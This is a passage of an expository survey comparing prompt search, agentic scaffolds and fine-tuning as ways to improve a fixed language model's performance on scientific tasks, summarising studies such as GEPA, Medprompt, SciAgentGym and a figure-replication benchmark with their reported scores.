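# Prompting, agentic scaffolding and fine-tuning compared as ways to get scientific work from a fixed language model

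## What stays fixed and what is changed

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and what it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay the same after training stops, but the quality of the model's work still varies a great deal. The same model may fail at a scientific task when a user types a bare request, and succeed when the request is better worded or when a program gives the model tools and lets it try again. Researchers have three broad methods for getting more out of a fixed model, meaning one whose weights do not change. They can improve the prompt (the instructions the model receives), build a scaffold, also called a harness (the program around the model), or use fine-tuning (further training that changes weights somewhere in the system). Researchers disagree about which method works best and how much any of them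 adds to what the model could do anyway.

### One task, four attempts

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents 310 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a figure from a published paper. The tasks come from 100 papers on machine learning and on AI for science. The agent (a model that acts through tools, step by step) receives the paper with one results figure removed, along with the figure's caption, internet access, a one-seventh slice of an H200 graphics processor and sixty minutes. It has to run real experiments, draw the missing plot and write up what it did. One task comes from a 2000 paper by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani on boosting, a technique that adds many crude decision rules together into a good classifier. The missing figure has ten panels, one for each input variable, and a sound replication shows much the same U-shaped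 curve in all ten. The agent must simulate the data, implement the algorithm, run it until the curves stop changing and extract each curve correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted such tasks in four arms, as the conditions of an experiment are called, with identical weights in each.

In the plain-prompt arm, GPT-5.5 ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a one-line prompt to read the task file and complete the task. But the task file is long and includes rules against fabricating data and advice on what makes a good replication. Codex also supplies tools and a loop of actions, so even the simplest arm contains a scaffold.

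An automatic process rewrote the searched prompt over 24 rounds. In each round, GPT-5.5 attempted ten training tasks, eight times each. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, then read the records of all earlier attempts, including the grader's comments, and wrote a new prompt. The final version is long and fairly stern, with instructions to list every panel and constant before coding, to train the real mechanism instead of a stand-in, and to keep working until no more than about five minutes remain.

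In another arm, GPT-5.5 worked in a different scaffold, directed by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that had not been trained for this role. Qwen could run commands and read, list, search and edit files, but its instructions forbade it to write code. It had to plan the research, give GPT-5.5 the coding in small pieces and judge what GPT-5.5 returned.

The last arm kept the scaffold and changed Qwen's weights by reinforcement learning on the training tasks. The trained model, which Falck and colleagues call Faraday, scored highest of the four. Untrained Qwen scored lowest, and the prompt found by search hardly improved on the plain one.

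### Prompts, weights and control flow

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on prompt search, uses a notation that helps to keep these changes apart. It writes a system as Φ = (M, C, X, Y). M is a list of modules M₁, M₂ and so on, each a call to a language model. C is the control flow, the program logic that determines when each module runs and which tools are used in between. X and Y describe the form of the system's inputs and outputs. Each module Mᵢ has a prompt πᵢ and weights θᵢ; Π stands for all the prompts and Θ for all the weights.

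A task then consists of an input x and some material m for the grader, such as a correct answer or a set of criteria. A metric μ turns the output into a score between 0 and 1. To improve the system is to find

(Π\*, Θ\*) = arg max E[ μ( Φ(x; Π, Θ), m ) ], using at most B rollouts,

where E is the average over tasks of the relevant kind, a rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and B is the budget.

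Agrawal and colleagues compare methods that alter prompts or weights, so they do not include C among the things to optimise. Scaffold builders mostly alter C by hand. *Meta-Harness* (2026) automates this with a coding agent that inspects the source code, scores and execution records of earlier harnesses and writes new ones, while the language model inside them stays fixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists harness decisions that fall under C, including how the program assembles the model's context, calls tools, parses replies, retries, summarises and stops.

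| Method | Prompts (Π) | Weights (Θ) | Control flow (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | New | Same | Same |
| New scaffold | Usually new as well | Same | New |
| Tuning the fixed model | Same | New | Same |
| Small replacement model | Depends on the study | Those of another model | Depends on the study |
| Trained helper model | The helper writes them, case by case | New in the helper only | Gains a step for the helper |

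Prompt and scaffold are less distinct than they appear in the table. A new scaffold nearly always includes new prompts, and *WHALE* (2026), which optimises harness and weights jointly, uses only two symbols, θ for the weights and h for the harness. The longer notation is still useful because prompt search and scaffold building require different resources and may fail for different reasons.

In the figure-replication arms, Qwen is M₁ and GPT-5.5 is M₂. Training changed θ₁ but not θ₂. The prompt GPT-5.5 received, π₂, was no longer a fixed text, because Qwen wrote a new one for each coding job, and a helper of this kind can affect the fixed model only through its prompt.

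### Three meanings of fine-tuning

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "fine-tuning", which covers three different experiments.

One option is to tune the fixed model itself. Agrawal and colleagues did this with Qwen3 8B, an open model small enough to train, using 24,000 rollouts of reinforcement learning, and compared the result with prompt search on an untouched copy. The tuned model is no longer fixed, so the comparison is between two models that started from the same weights. That is reasonable if the question is how best to spend a budget on Qwen3 8B. Outsiders can seldom tune the strongest models, however. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Train Your Advisor* that companies offer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 as services without access to their weights.

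Another approach is to tune a small model and use it in place of the large one. *Agent-R²* (2026), which covers office work, not science, trains a model of 4 billion parameters in two stages. The model first learns to imitate expert records of how to inspect files and build documents, then is trained by reinforcement learning against written criteria. The tuned model makes the documents itself. If such a model beats a large one given a plain prompt, the user has found a cheaper substitute but has learned nothing about what the large model could do with better direction.

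The remaining approach is to tune a helper model and leave the fixed model frozen. In the method of Asawa and colleagues, a small advisor model reads the task and writes advice, the frozen model answers with that advice in its input, and the answer's score is used to train the advisor. This needs no access to the frozen model's weights. The advisor writes different advice for each case, whereas a prompt found by search is the same for all of them. On a set of tax-filing problems, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The test set had only 25 problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the ordering matches the figure-replication study, in which adding a second model also made results worse until that model was trained.

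Helpers differ in how much they control. The advisor in *AdviSD* (2026) may abstain, and in one recorded interaction it did so seven times out of thirteen. At the other extreme, Faraday runs the whole project and uses GPT-5.5 as a tool. Proxy-tuning, an older technique, changes the large model's scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of giving it advice in words. It shifts those scores by the difference between the small model's tuned and untuned versions, so it requires access to the scores.

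### Rollouts, rewards and judges

These studies usually measure the resources a method uses by counting rollouts, but the resources needed for each rollout vary enormously. A rollout on a tax problem takes one or two model answers, while one on a figure-replication task can take an hour on a graphics processor. Agrawal and colleagues count scoring as part of the rollout, which is sensible when the grader is itself an agent.

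The reward is the number that training tries to raise. In the tax problems it is 1 for a correct sum and 0 for anything else. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in several of the studies above, runs a group of rollouts on the same task, compares their rewards, and adjusts the weights to make those with higher rewards more likely. Prompt search can use the same number, along with any text that comes with it, such as an error message or a grader's criticism.

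Researchers use held-out tasks only for the final test, not for training or prompt search. Without them, a prompt full of hints about particular tasks would look like a general improvement. Falck and colleagues trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and held out 68 from AI-for-science papers. This split is a harder test than a random one because the field changes as well as the tasks.

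A rubric judge is a language model that grades work against written criteria for the task. Scientific work often needs one, because a task may have many acceptable solutions and no single answer that a script could check. For each figure, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without access to the original plot. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, then had ten minutes to examine the agent's code, history and results. It gave marks between 0 and 1 on five points:

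- how closely the figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent acted honestly

The average is the score, and it is also the reward during training. On the boosting task, a plot with two or five panels instead of ten gets about half marks for resemblance.

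### Why the comparison matters

Evaluators who use weak methods will underestimate a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives this as a main reason for studying elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has but does not show by default. The institute's techniques include better prompts, tools, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of agents that criticise each other. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

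In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025 by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Corrections to the grading raised the second score to 95%. The scaffold and the grader, rather than the model, therefore accounted for most of the failures in the 42% run. According to the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the Claude Code run cost $87, while the standard run cost more than $150. Claude Code did not improve the score of every model, since the earlier Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the standard scaffold and 42% in Claude Code.

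Newer models show the same pattern. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on 98 laboratory-analysis tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points lower. GLM-5.3-Flash ranked second of the four in Claude Code and last in Codex. Scores also go out of date quickly. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 11 to 20 points in every field when both ran in Codex, so results with GPT-5.5 are better evidence about methods than about what AI can now do.

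Developers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a method with something the model could already do. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) separates two ways a new harness can raise a score. The model may succeed more often on tasks it already solved some of the time, or it may solve tasks that were previously out of reach. The test is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If single attempts improve but the set of tasks solved in many attempts stays the same, the harness has made the model more reliable without widening the range of tasks it can solve. The same doubt applies to training. In a small sample for *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a human checker confirmed ten reasoning steps that appeared in a trained model's successful solutions and were missing from the untrained model's failed ones. Nine of the ten appeared elsewhere in the untrained model's output. Reliability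 may well be worth paying for, but a developer who mistakes it for a new ability could overlook a cheaper way to get it.

Researchers hold four views on these problems. Agrawal and colleagues favour prompt search because they think a model can learn more per attempt from a written account of its failures than training can from a score alone. Advocates of scaffolds argue that tools, loops and teams of agents get work from a model that no change of prompt wording would, and the jump on CORE-Bench supports them. Falck and colleagues prefer to train a small model because they think abilities stored in weights are more flexible and generalise better than those written into code. Others think the base model matters more than anything built around it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) supports this view with five research tasks on which changing the model made a larger difference than changing the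 harness, which had only a minor effect.

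## The case for searching for a better prompt

Anyone who can call a model can search for a better prompt, without training hardware or access to the model's weights. The search produces text that a person can read and correct. Its supporters also claim that, on the same model, rewriting the instructions can raise scores more than reinforcement learning does, with far fewer attempts.

### What a failed attempt contains

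When an agent's program fails to compile, the compiler prints the offending line and the reason it stopped, and the grader then gives a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning uses only the 0. A reward with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the full record of the attempt holds much more, since it contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and any text the grader produced while scoring. Current language models can read such records and work out what went wrong, so a single failure may be enough to suggest a new rule. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing when they all fail.

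In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial puzzle in which a model must find a path between two points in a network and almost never succeeds at first. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 training steps. When they alternated training with prompt search, using feedback that showed where a proposed path went wrong, the reward began to rise around step 50.

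The argument holds only if the grader produces useful text and the model can act on it. An instruction can specify which theorem to try, but it is unlikely to make the model much better at algebra.

### How GEPA works

Agrawal and colleagues built the prompt-search method GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) on this idea. It starts with a set of training tasks and a short prompt for each module of a system, and proceeds as follows.

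1. Split the tasks into a feedback set, from which the search learns, and a validation set, which serves only to compare prompts. Score the starting system on every validation task.
2. Pick a parent from the pool of candidate systems. At the start the pool has one member.
3. Pick one module, taking the modules in turn, and run the parent on a minibatch of three tasks from the feedback set.
4. Show a language model the module's current prompt, the records of the three runs, the scores and the grader's comments. This reflection model writes a new prompt for the module.
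5. Run the changed system on the same three tasks. If its average score is no higher, discard it. Otherwise add it to the pool and score it on every validation task.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget of rollouts runs out, then return the candidate with the best validation average.

The prompts become much longer during optimization. One module in the experiments writes the second search query for questions that need several documents. Its starting prompt only lists the inputs and the output. The final prompt includes instructions to search for what is still missing, because the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

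Step 2 is less obvious than it looks. Always extending the candidate with the best average seems sensible, but the search then tends to get stuck on one idea. GEPA also gives a chance to candidates that are best on individual tasks. Suppose the pool holds three prompts, with these scores on four validation tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
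| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.600 |

B and C tie for the best score on tasks 1 and 3, A is best on task 2, and B is best on task 4. GEPA then removes any prompt if another is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. B beats C by this rule, so GEPA removes C, even though C has a higher average score than A. B now leads on three tasks and A on one, so GEPA picks B as the parent with probability 3/4 and A with probability 1/4. Keeping A is useful because it contains something that works on task 2, and a descendant may combine that with other improvements.

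This rule made a large difference. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average over the starting prompts. A version that always extended the best candidate gained 6.1, and one that kept the top four gained 5.1.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The comparison with GRPO on Qwen3 8B covers six tasks, with 24,000 GRPO rollouts on each. All scores below are percentages on held-out tasks.

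| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding the documents to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
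| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA beats GRPO by about 6 points on average and wins five of the six tasks, but nearly all of its lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average advantage is less than one point. HotpotQA and HoVer both require a system to search for documents in several steps, and the feedback listed the documents it had still to find. Feedback could hardly be more helpful than that, so the argument from information should work best on these two tasks. On AIME-2025, where GRPO won by 6 points, a comment can add much less.

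The paper's best-known figure, up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full search used 3,593, because no one could know at that point that a better prompt wouldn't turn up. Across tasks, GEPA's full searches used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. Most of these rollouts were used to score candidate prompts on the validation set, and GEPA learned from only 79 to 737 per task.

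Prompt search also works on commercial models. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score over the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones (here with rank 16, a fairly small setting). Each of the 500 training steps made twelve attempts at each of four tasks, which gives the 24,000 rollouts. The learning rate was 0.00001, and a penalty with weight 0.01 discouraged drift from the original model. They checked validation scores every 20 steps so they could stop early, and tried several values of the learning rate, the penalty and the limit on update size by hand. They also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA alone probably does not explain GRPO's poor results.

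The training baseline was a fair effort, but it was not well tuned. On HotpotQA, 24,000 rollouts raised the score by one point, and on IFBench the trained model did worse than the untrained one. These results may reflect a poor training recipe as much as a limitation of training in general.

The strongest evidence for that reading comes from Tiwari and colleagues, whose team includes Lakshya Agrawal, first author of the GEPA paper. They also used Qwen3 8B, but with a different reinforcement learning recipe and much longer runs. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, GEPA raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4%. On a hard version of HoVer, GEPA raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, while reinforcement learning reached 19.7%. Reinforcement learning reached its CodeIO score after 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts each, about 280,000 in total and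 more than ten times as many as GRPO had in the GEPA paper. So prompt search seems to learn faster at first, and training overtakes it when attempts are plentiful. Tiwari and colleagues write that prompt search typically cannot match the gains from changing weights. They recommend alternating the two, which gave the best results on both tasks, 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on HoVer.

None of the six tasks in the original comparison is scientific research. Agrawal and colleagues came closest in a side experiment in which GPT-4o wrote low-level code for an AMD chip. When GPT-4o was given up to ten rounds of error messages, its code used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. GEPA raised this to 30.52% by searching on the same programs it was meant to improve, and one prompt from that search reached 26.85% by itself. The experiment did not compare GEPA with training the model.

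### Medprompt and the medical models

The best-known comparison of prompting and tuning in a scientific field dates from 2023. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) set out to show that GPT-4, using a prompting procedure called Medprompt, could match Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on medical questions. Many researchers at the time assumed that a general model could not match one trained for medicine.

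Medprompt first has GPT-4 write an explanation and an answer for each training question. It discards every explanation that leads to a wrong answer. For a new question, it retrieves the five most similar training questions and places them in the prompt with their explanations. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most frequent answer.

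On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt, while Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. Medprompt also matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on the other eight datasets. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples included its own explanations and 83.8% when they included explanations by human experts. Nori and colleagues had set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the ones they had worked with, so they had not simply fitted the procedure to the test.

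But GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models, so the result cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. Nori and colleagues could have tested the fixed-model question by fine-tuning GPT-4 on the same medical data or running an untuned PaLM 2 with Medprompt, but they did neither. Med-PaLM 2 also combined tuning with an elaborate prompting scheme of its own, which used as many as 44 calls per question. A later paper in the same line of work, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), attributes the decline of specialist medical models mainly to the growth of general ones, which is an argument about base models rather than prompts.

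Medprompt is also partly a scaffold by the definitions used here, because retrieving examples and taking a vote change the control flow.

### Prompt search on scientific tasks

The most convincing of several later tests of GEPA on scientific and medical material is *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026). A model reads a clinical note and decides whether it contains an error. During the search, the feedback included the faulty sentence and its correction. Over two held-out test sets with 925 notes in all, GPT-5's score rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, close to the better of two doctors (79.6%) and above the other (71.6%). The search used only notes derived from exam questions, yet GPT-5 improved even more on real hospital notes, from 57.6% to 72.9%. Qwen3-32B gained 11 points overall. The two smallest Qwen3 models, with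 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, gained nothing, as one would expect if a model must be able to act on the prompt's advice to benefit from it. The study did not include a fine-tuned model, so it shows that prompt search can work well on a medical task but not whether fine-tuning would have worked better.

*Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) applied a simplified GEPA to graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and to algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 88.9% to 94.4% on the science questions and from 91.7% to 100% on the proofs. Every score in the study is a multiple of 1/36, which implies 36 problems per test. The science gain is therefore two questions, or one compared with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The final prompts did not reliably help three other models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 a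 hand-written prompt did better on both tests. Prompts transferred better in earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues, where those found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points.

The largest gain on a scientific task comes from a company report, *Teaching an Open Model to Do Science* (Jakimovski, Kovachovska and Panahi, 2026), published as a guest post on the site of the model developer Arcee. It describes one GEPA pass on Arcee's Trinity Mini before any reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reflection model. On BioReason, where the model infers a protein's functions from biological evidence, the validation score rose by about 84%. On Drug Tool, where it investigates biomedical questions with search tools, the score rose by 7.7%. Both figures are relative increases, measured on validation data during the search rather than on held-out data. BioReason also requires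 the answer as a single object in a strict data format, so a model that often gets the format wrong can gain a great deal from clearer instructions without learning any biology. After reinforcement learning with the new prompts, some of their advantage over the original prompts remained on one task, but most of it disappeared on the other.

Validation gains need this caution because a search that tries many prompts and keeps the winner will report some improvement even if all the prompts are equally good. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the size of this illusion as roughly

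(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation tasks, k the number of candidates and σ the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference in score between the new prompt and the old. In one of their GEPA runs, with 100 tasks, nine candidates and σ = 0.181, luck alone could produce about 3.8 points. The search reported a gain of 1.3, and on held-out tasks the new prompt scored 0.8 points below the old one. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise of 84%, but it could account for a good part of one of 7.7%.

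### What the search writes down

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a successful search had learned. Their agent, built on GPT-5.4, looks up sources and writes a report with citations. The reward is zero if the answer is wrong, and otherwise depends on how well the cited sources support the claims. They searched with 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and only 240 rollouts, then tested on 500 tasks whose topics did not appear in the search. The reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and two more searches from different random starts also produced significant gains.

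Lumer and colleagues then tested the claim about text feedback. Normally, the reflection model received separate comments on each aspect of the citations. When they replaced these comments with one overall number and changed nothing else, the resulting prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompt. They ran each version only twice, but no one has produced a more direct confirmation of the GEPA argument, and the task resembles a literature review.

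Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key to the training questions. This is less surprising given that GEPA's published instructions to the reflection model are to collect niche facts about the task and put them in the prompt. The answer key was useless, even on the questions it covered. The gain came from the prompt's general advice about searching and citing, and a version of that advice written by a person produced most of the same improvement. In this case, the prompt search was valuable for finding the advice, and a person who already knew it could have skipped the search.

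Memorised detail can also do harm. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on command-line tasks in two phases. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly with lessons about named tasks, and performance on new tasks fell. Even sound advice in a prompt found by search tends to help mainly on the task it was written for. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), a prompt gained 7.1 points on its original task and lost 0.3 on others.

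Newer models may also gain less from a better prompt. Giummarra and colleagues repeated the GEPA experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. On held-out competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's score rose from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%, although DeepSeek improved mostly by giving complete answers in a form the grader could read. On HotpotQA, where GEPA had beaten GRPO by the most, neither model improved, and the search with Qwen returned its starting prompt. However, Agrawal and colleagues' system had to find the HotpotQA documents, while Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs that included the right ones, so advice about how to search could not help.

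Prompt search also hardly helped when Falck and colleagues tried it on figure replication. Asawa and colleagues used it to fit GPT-5's answers to individual users' preferences, and it succeeded 40–60% of the time, compared with 85–100% for their trained advisors.

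## The case for tools, loops and teams of agents

Prompt search changes what a model reads before it starts work, but it does not let the model do anything new. Scientists look things up, calculate, run experiments, find their mistakes and revise. A model that gives one answer and stops can only draw on what it learned in training, which may include which drugs block a protein. It cannot know the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run, and it may make mistakes in a long calculation that a few lines of code would get right. Advocates of scaffolds therefore want to give the model tools, a loop in which it sees the results of its actions, and sometimes other agents to work with. They can cite Claude Opus 4.5, whose score on CORE-Bench jumped when it ran in Claude Code. Sceptics can cite the Corral study, which found that scaffolds matter little compared with the base model.

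### One agent in a loop

The simplest scaffold of this kind is a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought about what to do next and why, then an action, which is a call to a tool. The program runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment with 1,780 scientific tools for agents that work this way. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find which visible wavelengths a thin film reflects most strongly. The film was 350 nanometres thick, with a refractive index of 1.4, lower than that of the material on either side.

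1. Claude called a thin-film calculator. The problem gave no exact values for the surrounding materials, so Claude used 1.5 and 1.6. The tool returned an error.
2. Claude tried another tool with the same numbers, which returned peaks at 391.85 and 653.33 nanometres.
3. It checked each peak with a tool that calculates the extra optical path of light crossing the film, and got 980 nanometres both times.
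4. It tried twice to plot the whole spectrum. Both calls failed because the wavelength range was in the wrong format.
5. It answered 392 and 653.33 nanometres, which is correct.

Three of the six calls failed, but the first failure added only one extra call because Claude switched tools after receiving the error. A physicist could solve this problem on paper by dividing 980 by 1.5 and by 2.5, so the example shows how the loop works but is weaker evidence that one is needed.

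The benchmark has 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Most have several sub-questions, and a model must get all of them right to solve the task. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 30.4 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 |
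| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 23.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 17.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, fine-tuned | 17.4 | 25.2 |

Tools helped 17 of the 19 models in the full comparison, and the average score rose from 23.3% to 28.3%. Scores rose most in the life sciences, by 8.4 points on average compared with about 2.5 in physics, probably because many of the biology tasks depend on facts in databases.

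These gains probably overstate how much tools help with science in general. Shen and colleagues started with about 5,000 questions, discarded those that four strong models mostly answered correctly without tools, and kept only tasks that the tools could solve. They also designed the tools by analysing the same collections of questions, and gave each agent only the tools relevant to its task. In a biology task, the model had to say whether it would be easy or difficult to replace one plasmid (a small ring of DNA) with another in *E. coli*. One of its tools, of a kind few biologists have, calculated the difficulty of exactly that operation and returned 8.54 out of 10 with the label "Difficult". In addition, only the prompt for the version with tools included an instruction to make a plan first.

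Even with tools, GPT-5 solved only 34.6% of tasks that take eight or more steps, compared with 58.8% of those that take up to three. Weaker models often wasted their tool calls. Qwen3-VL 8B made about 17 calls per task, while GPT-5 made between three and four. In one engineering problem, a version of the 8B model repeated the same stress calculation until it reached the limit of 50 rounds. Error messages help only if the model reacts to them, and the median model changed its next action after just a third of its errors.

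Shen and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning the 4B and 8B models on 11,074 records of tool use. They made the records by chaining tools whose outputs fit each other's inputs, running the chains, and having a language model write a question that each chain would answer. Fine-tuning and scaffolding worked best together in this study. For the 8B model, tools alone and training alone each raised the score from 18.4% to about 23%, and the two together raised it to 30.1%. Training raised the 4B model's score by 5.5 points when it had tools, but by almost nothing when it didn't. Some of the records included a failed call and its correction, and an 8B model trained without these reached only 26.6%. Training on everyday tools such as calendars and web search lowered the score to 18.5%.

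The fine-tuned 8B model also beat Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct, but that comparison is rough because the scores leave out tasks on which a model never responded. The large model scored 5.0% on materials science, which is possible only if 17 of the 37 tasks were left out. The large model's thinking version scored 28.0% overall, much closer to the small model's result.

In much scientific work, mistakes produce no error message, and a report that lacks a control experiment still looks finished. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (2026) describes a scaffold, AutoSciRub, in which the agent first turns a vague research instruction into specific criteria, then checks its report against them and revises whatever falls short. On ResearchClawBench, a science benchmark, AutoSciRub raised scores by an average of 2.1 points across three models in Codex and 3.0 points across three harnesses running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.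 The gains are small, but Codex already supplies tools and a loop, so they measure only the effect of the criteria and the extra revision.

### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

An agent in a plain loop rereads its whole history at every step, so its input grows with each tool call. In a common alternative, an orchestrator agent makes the plan and hands small jobs to sub-agents. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simple system of this kind from Qwen3 models in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* One sub-agent searches the web, another writes and runs Python, and a third reads files. They cannot communicate with one another. The orchestrator works from a short record of the plan, the steps so far and their results.

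One question came with a spreadsheet in which each cell represented a plot of land. The system had to determine whether a round trip could pass through every green plot exactly once. The orchestrator had the file reader extract the colours, then sent the grid to the coding sub-agent, which worked out which plots were adjacent and checked for a route. The system correctly answered that no such route existed. Without tools, the same model could only reply that it needed the data.

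The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy in per cent. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning at length before it acts or answers.

| Setting | GPQA (graduate science) | AIME (competition mathematics) | GAIA (general tool use) | MuSiQue (linked facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 44.9 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| No tools, with thinking | 50.0 | 36.7 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Tools through sub-agents | 42.4 | 20.0 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
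| Tools through sub-agents, with orchestrator thinking | 58.6 | 55.0 | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Tools alone helped most with questions that depend on outside information, but slightly lowered the score on GPQA, the science test. Żywot and colleagues found cases in which the model had a fact right but replaced it with a wrong search result. Thinking made tool use more sensible. On a question about a line of dialogue in a video, the orchestrator without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it found the line with one web search.

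Tools cannot explain the jump in the last row on GPQA and AIME, because the thinking orchestrator made only five tool calls on GPQA's 198 questions and none on AIME. When Żywot and colleagues removed the short record of plans and results, accuracy fell to 36.7% on AIME and 50.5% on GPQA, almost exactly the scores with thinking and no scaffold. On reasoning questions, the scaffold seems to have helped by letting the model plan, summarise its progress and go over the problem again. AIME has only 60 problems, so the gap between 36.7% and 55.0% is 11 problems.

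Splitting the work among several agents added little on the tests where tools mattered most. A single Qwen3 8B with thinking and direct access to the same tools scored 21.8% on GAIA and 13.0% on MuSiQue, answering two fewer questions correctly than the team on each test. But the team was much faster, taking 8.5 seconds per question against 24.8, partly because the orchestrator did not reread its full history. The team also matched a single Qwen3 32B with thinking and tools on GAIA and beat it by ten points on AIME. The size of the sub-agents hardly mattered, since the team still scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7B sub-agents under the same thinking 8B orchestrator.

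### Getting an agent to keep working

Agents often stop long before they have used the resources available to them. *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, published in June 2026 by Fulcrum, a group that studies long-running agents, introduced a task for measuring this. An optimiser agent writes a prompt that another model uses to write poems. A judge model scores the poems against a rubric that the optimiser cannot see. The optimiser can test each prompt on any number of poems, but each scored poem uses one label from a fixed budget. When the optimiser finishes, the judge scores poems written with its final prompt on new topics.

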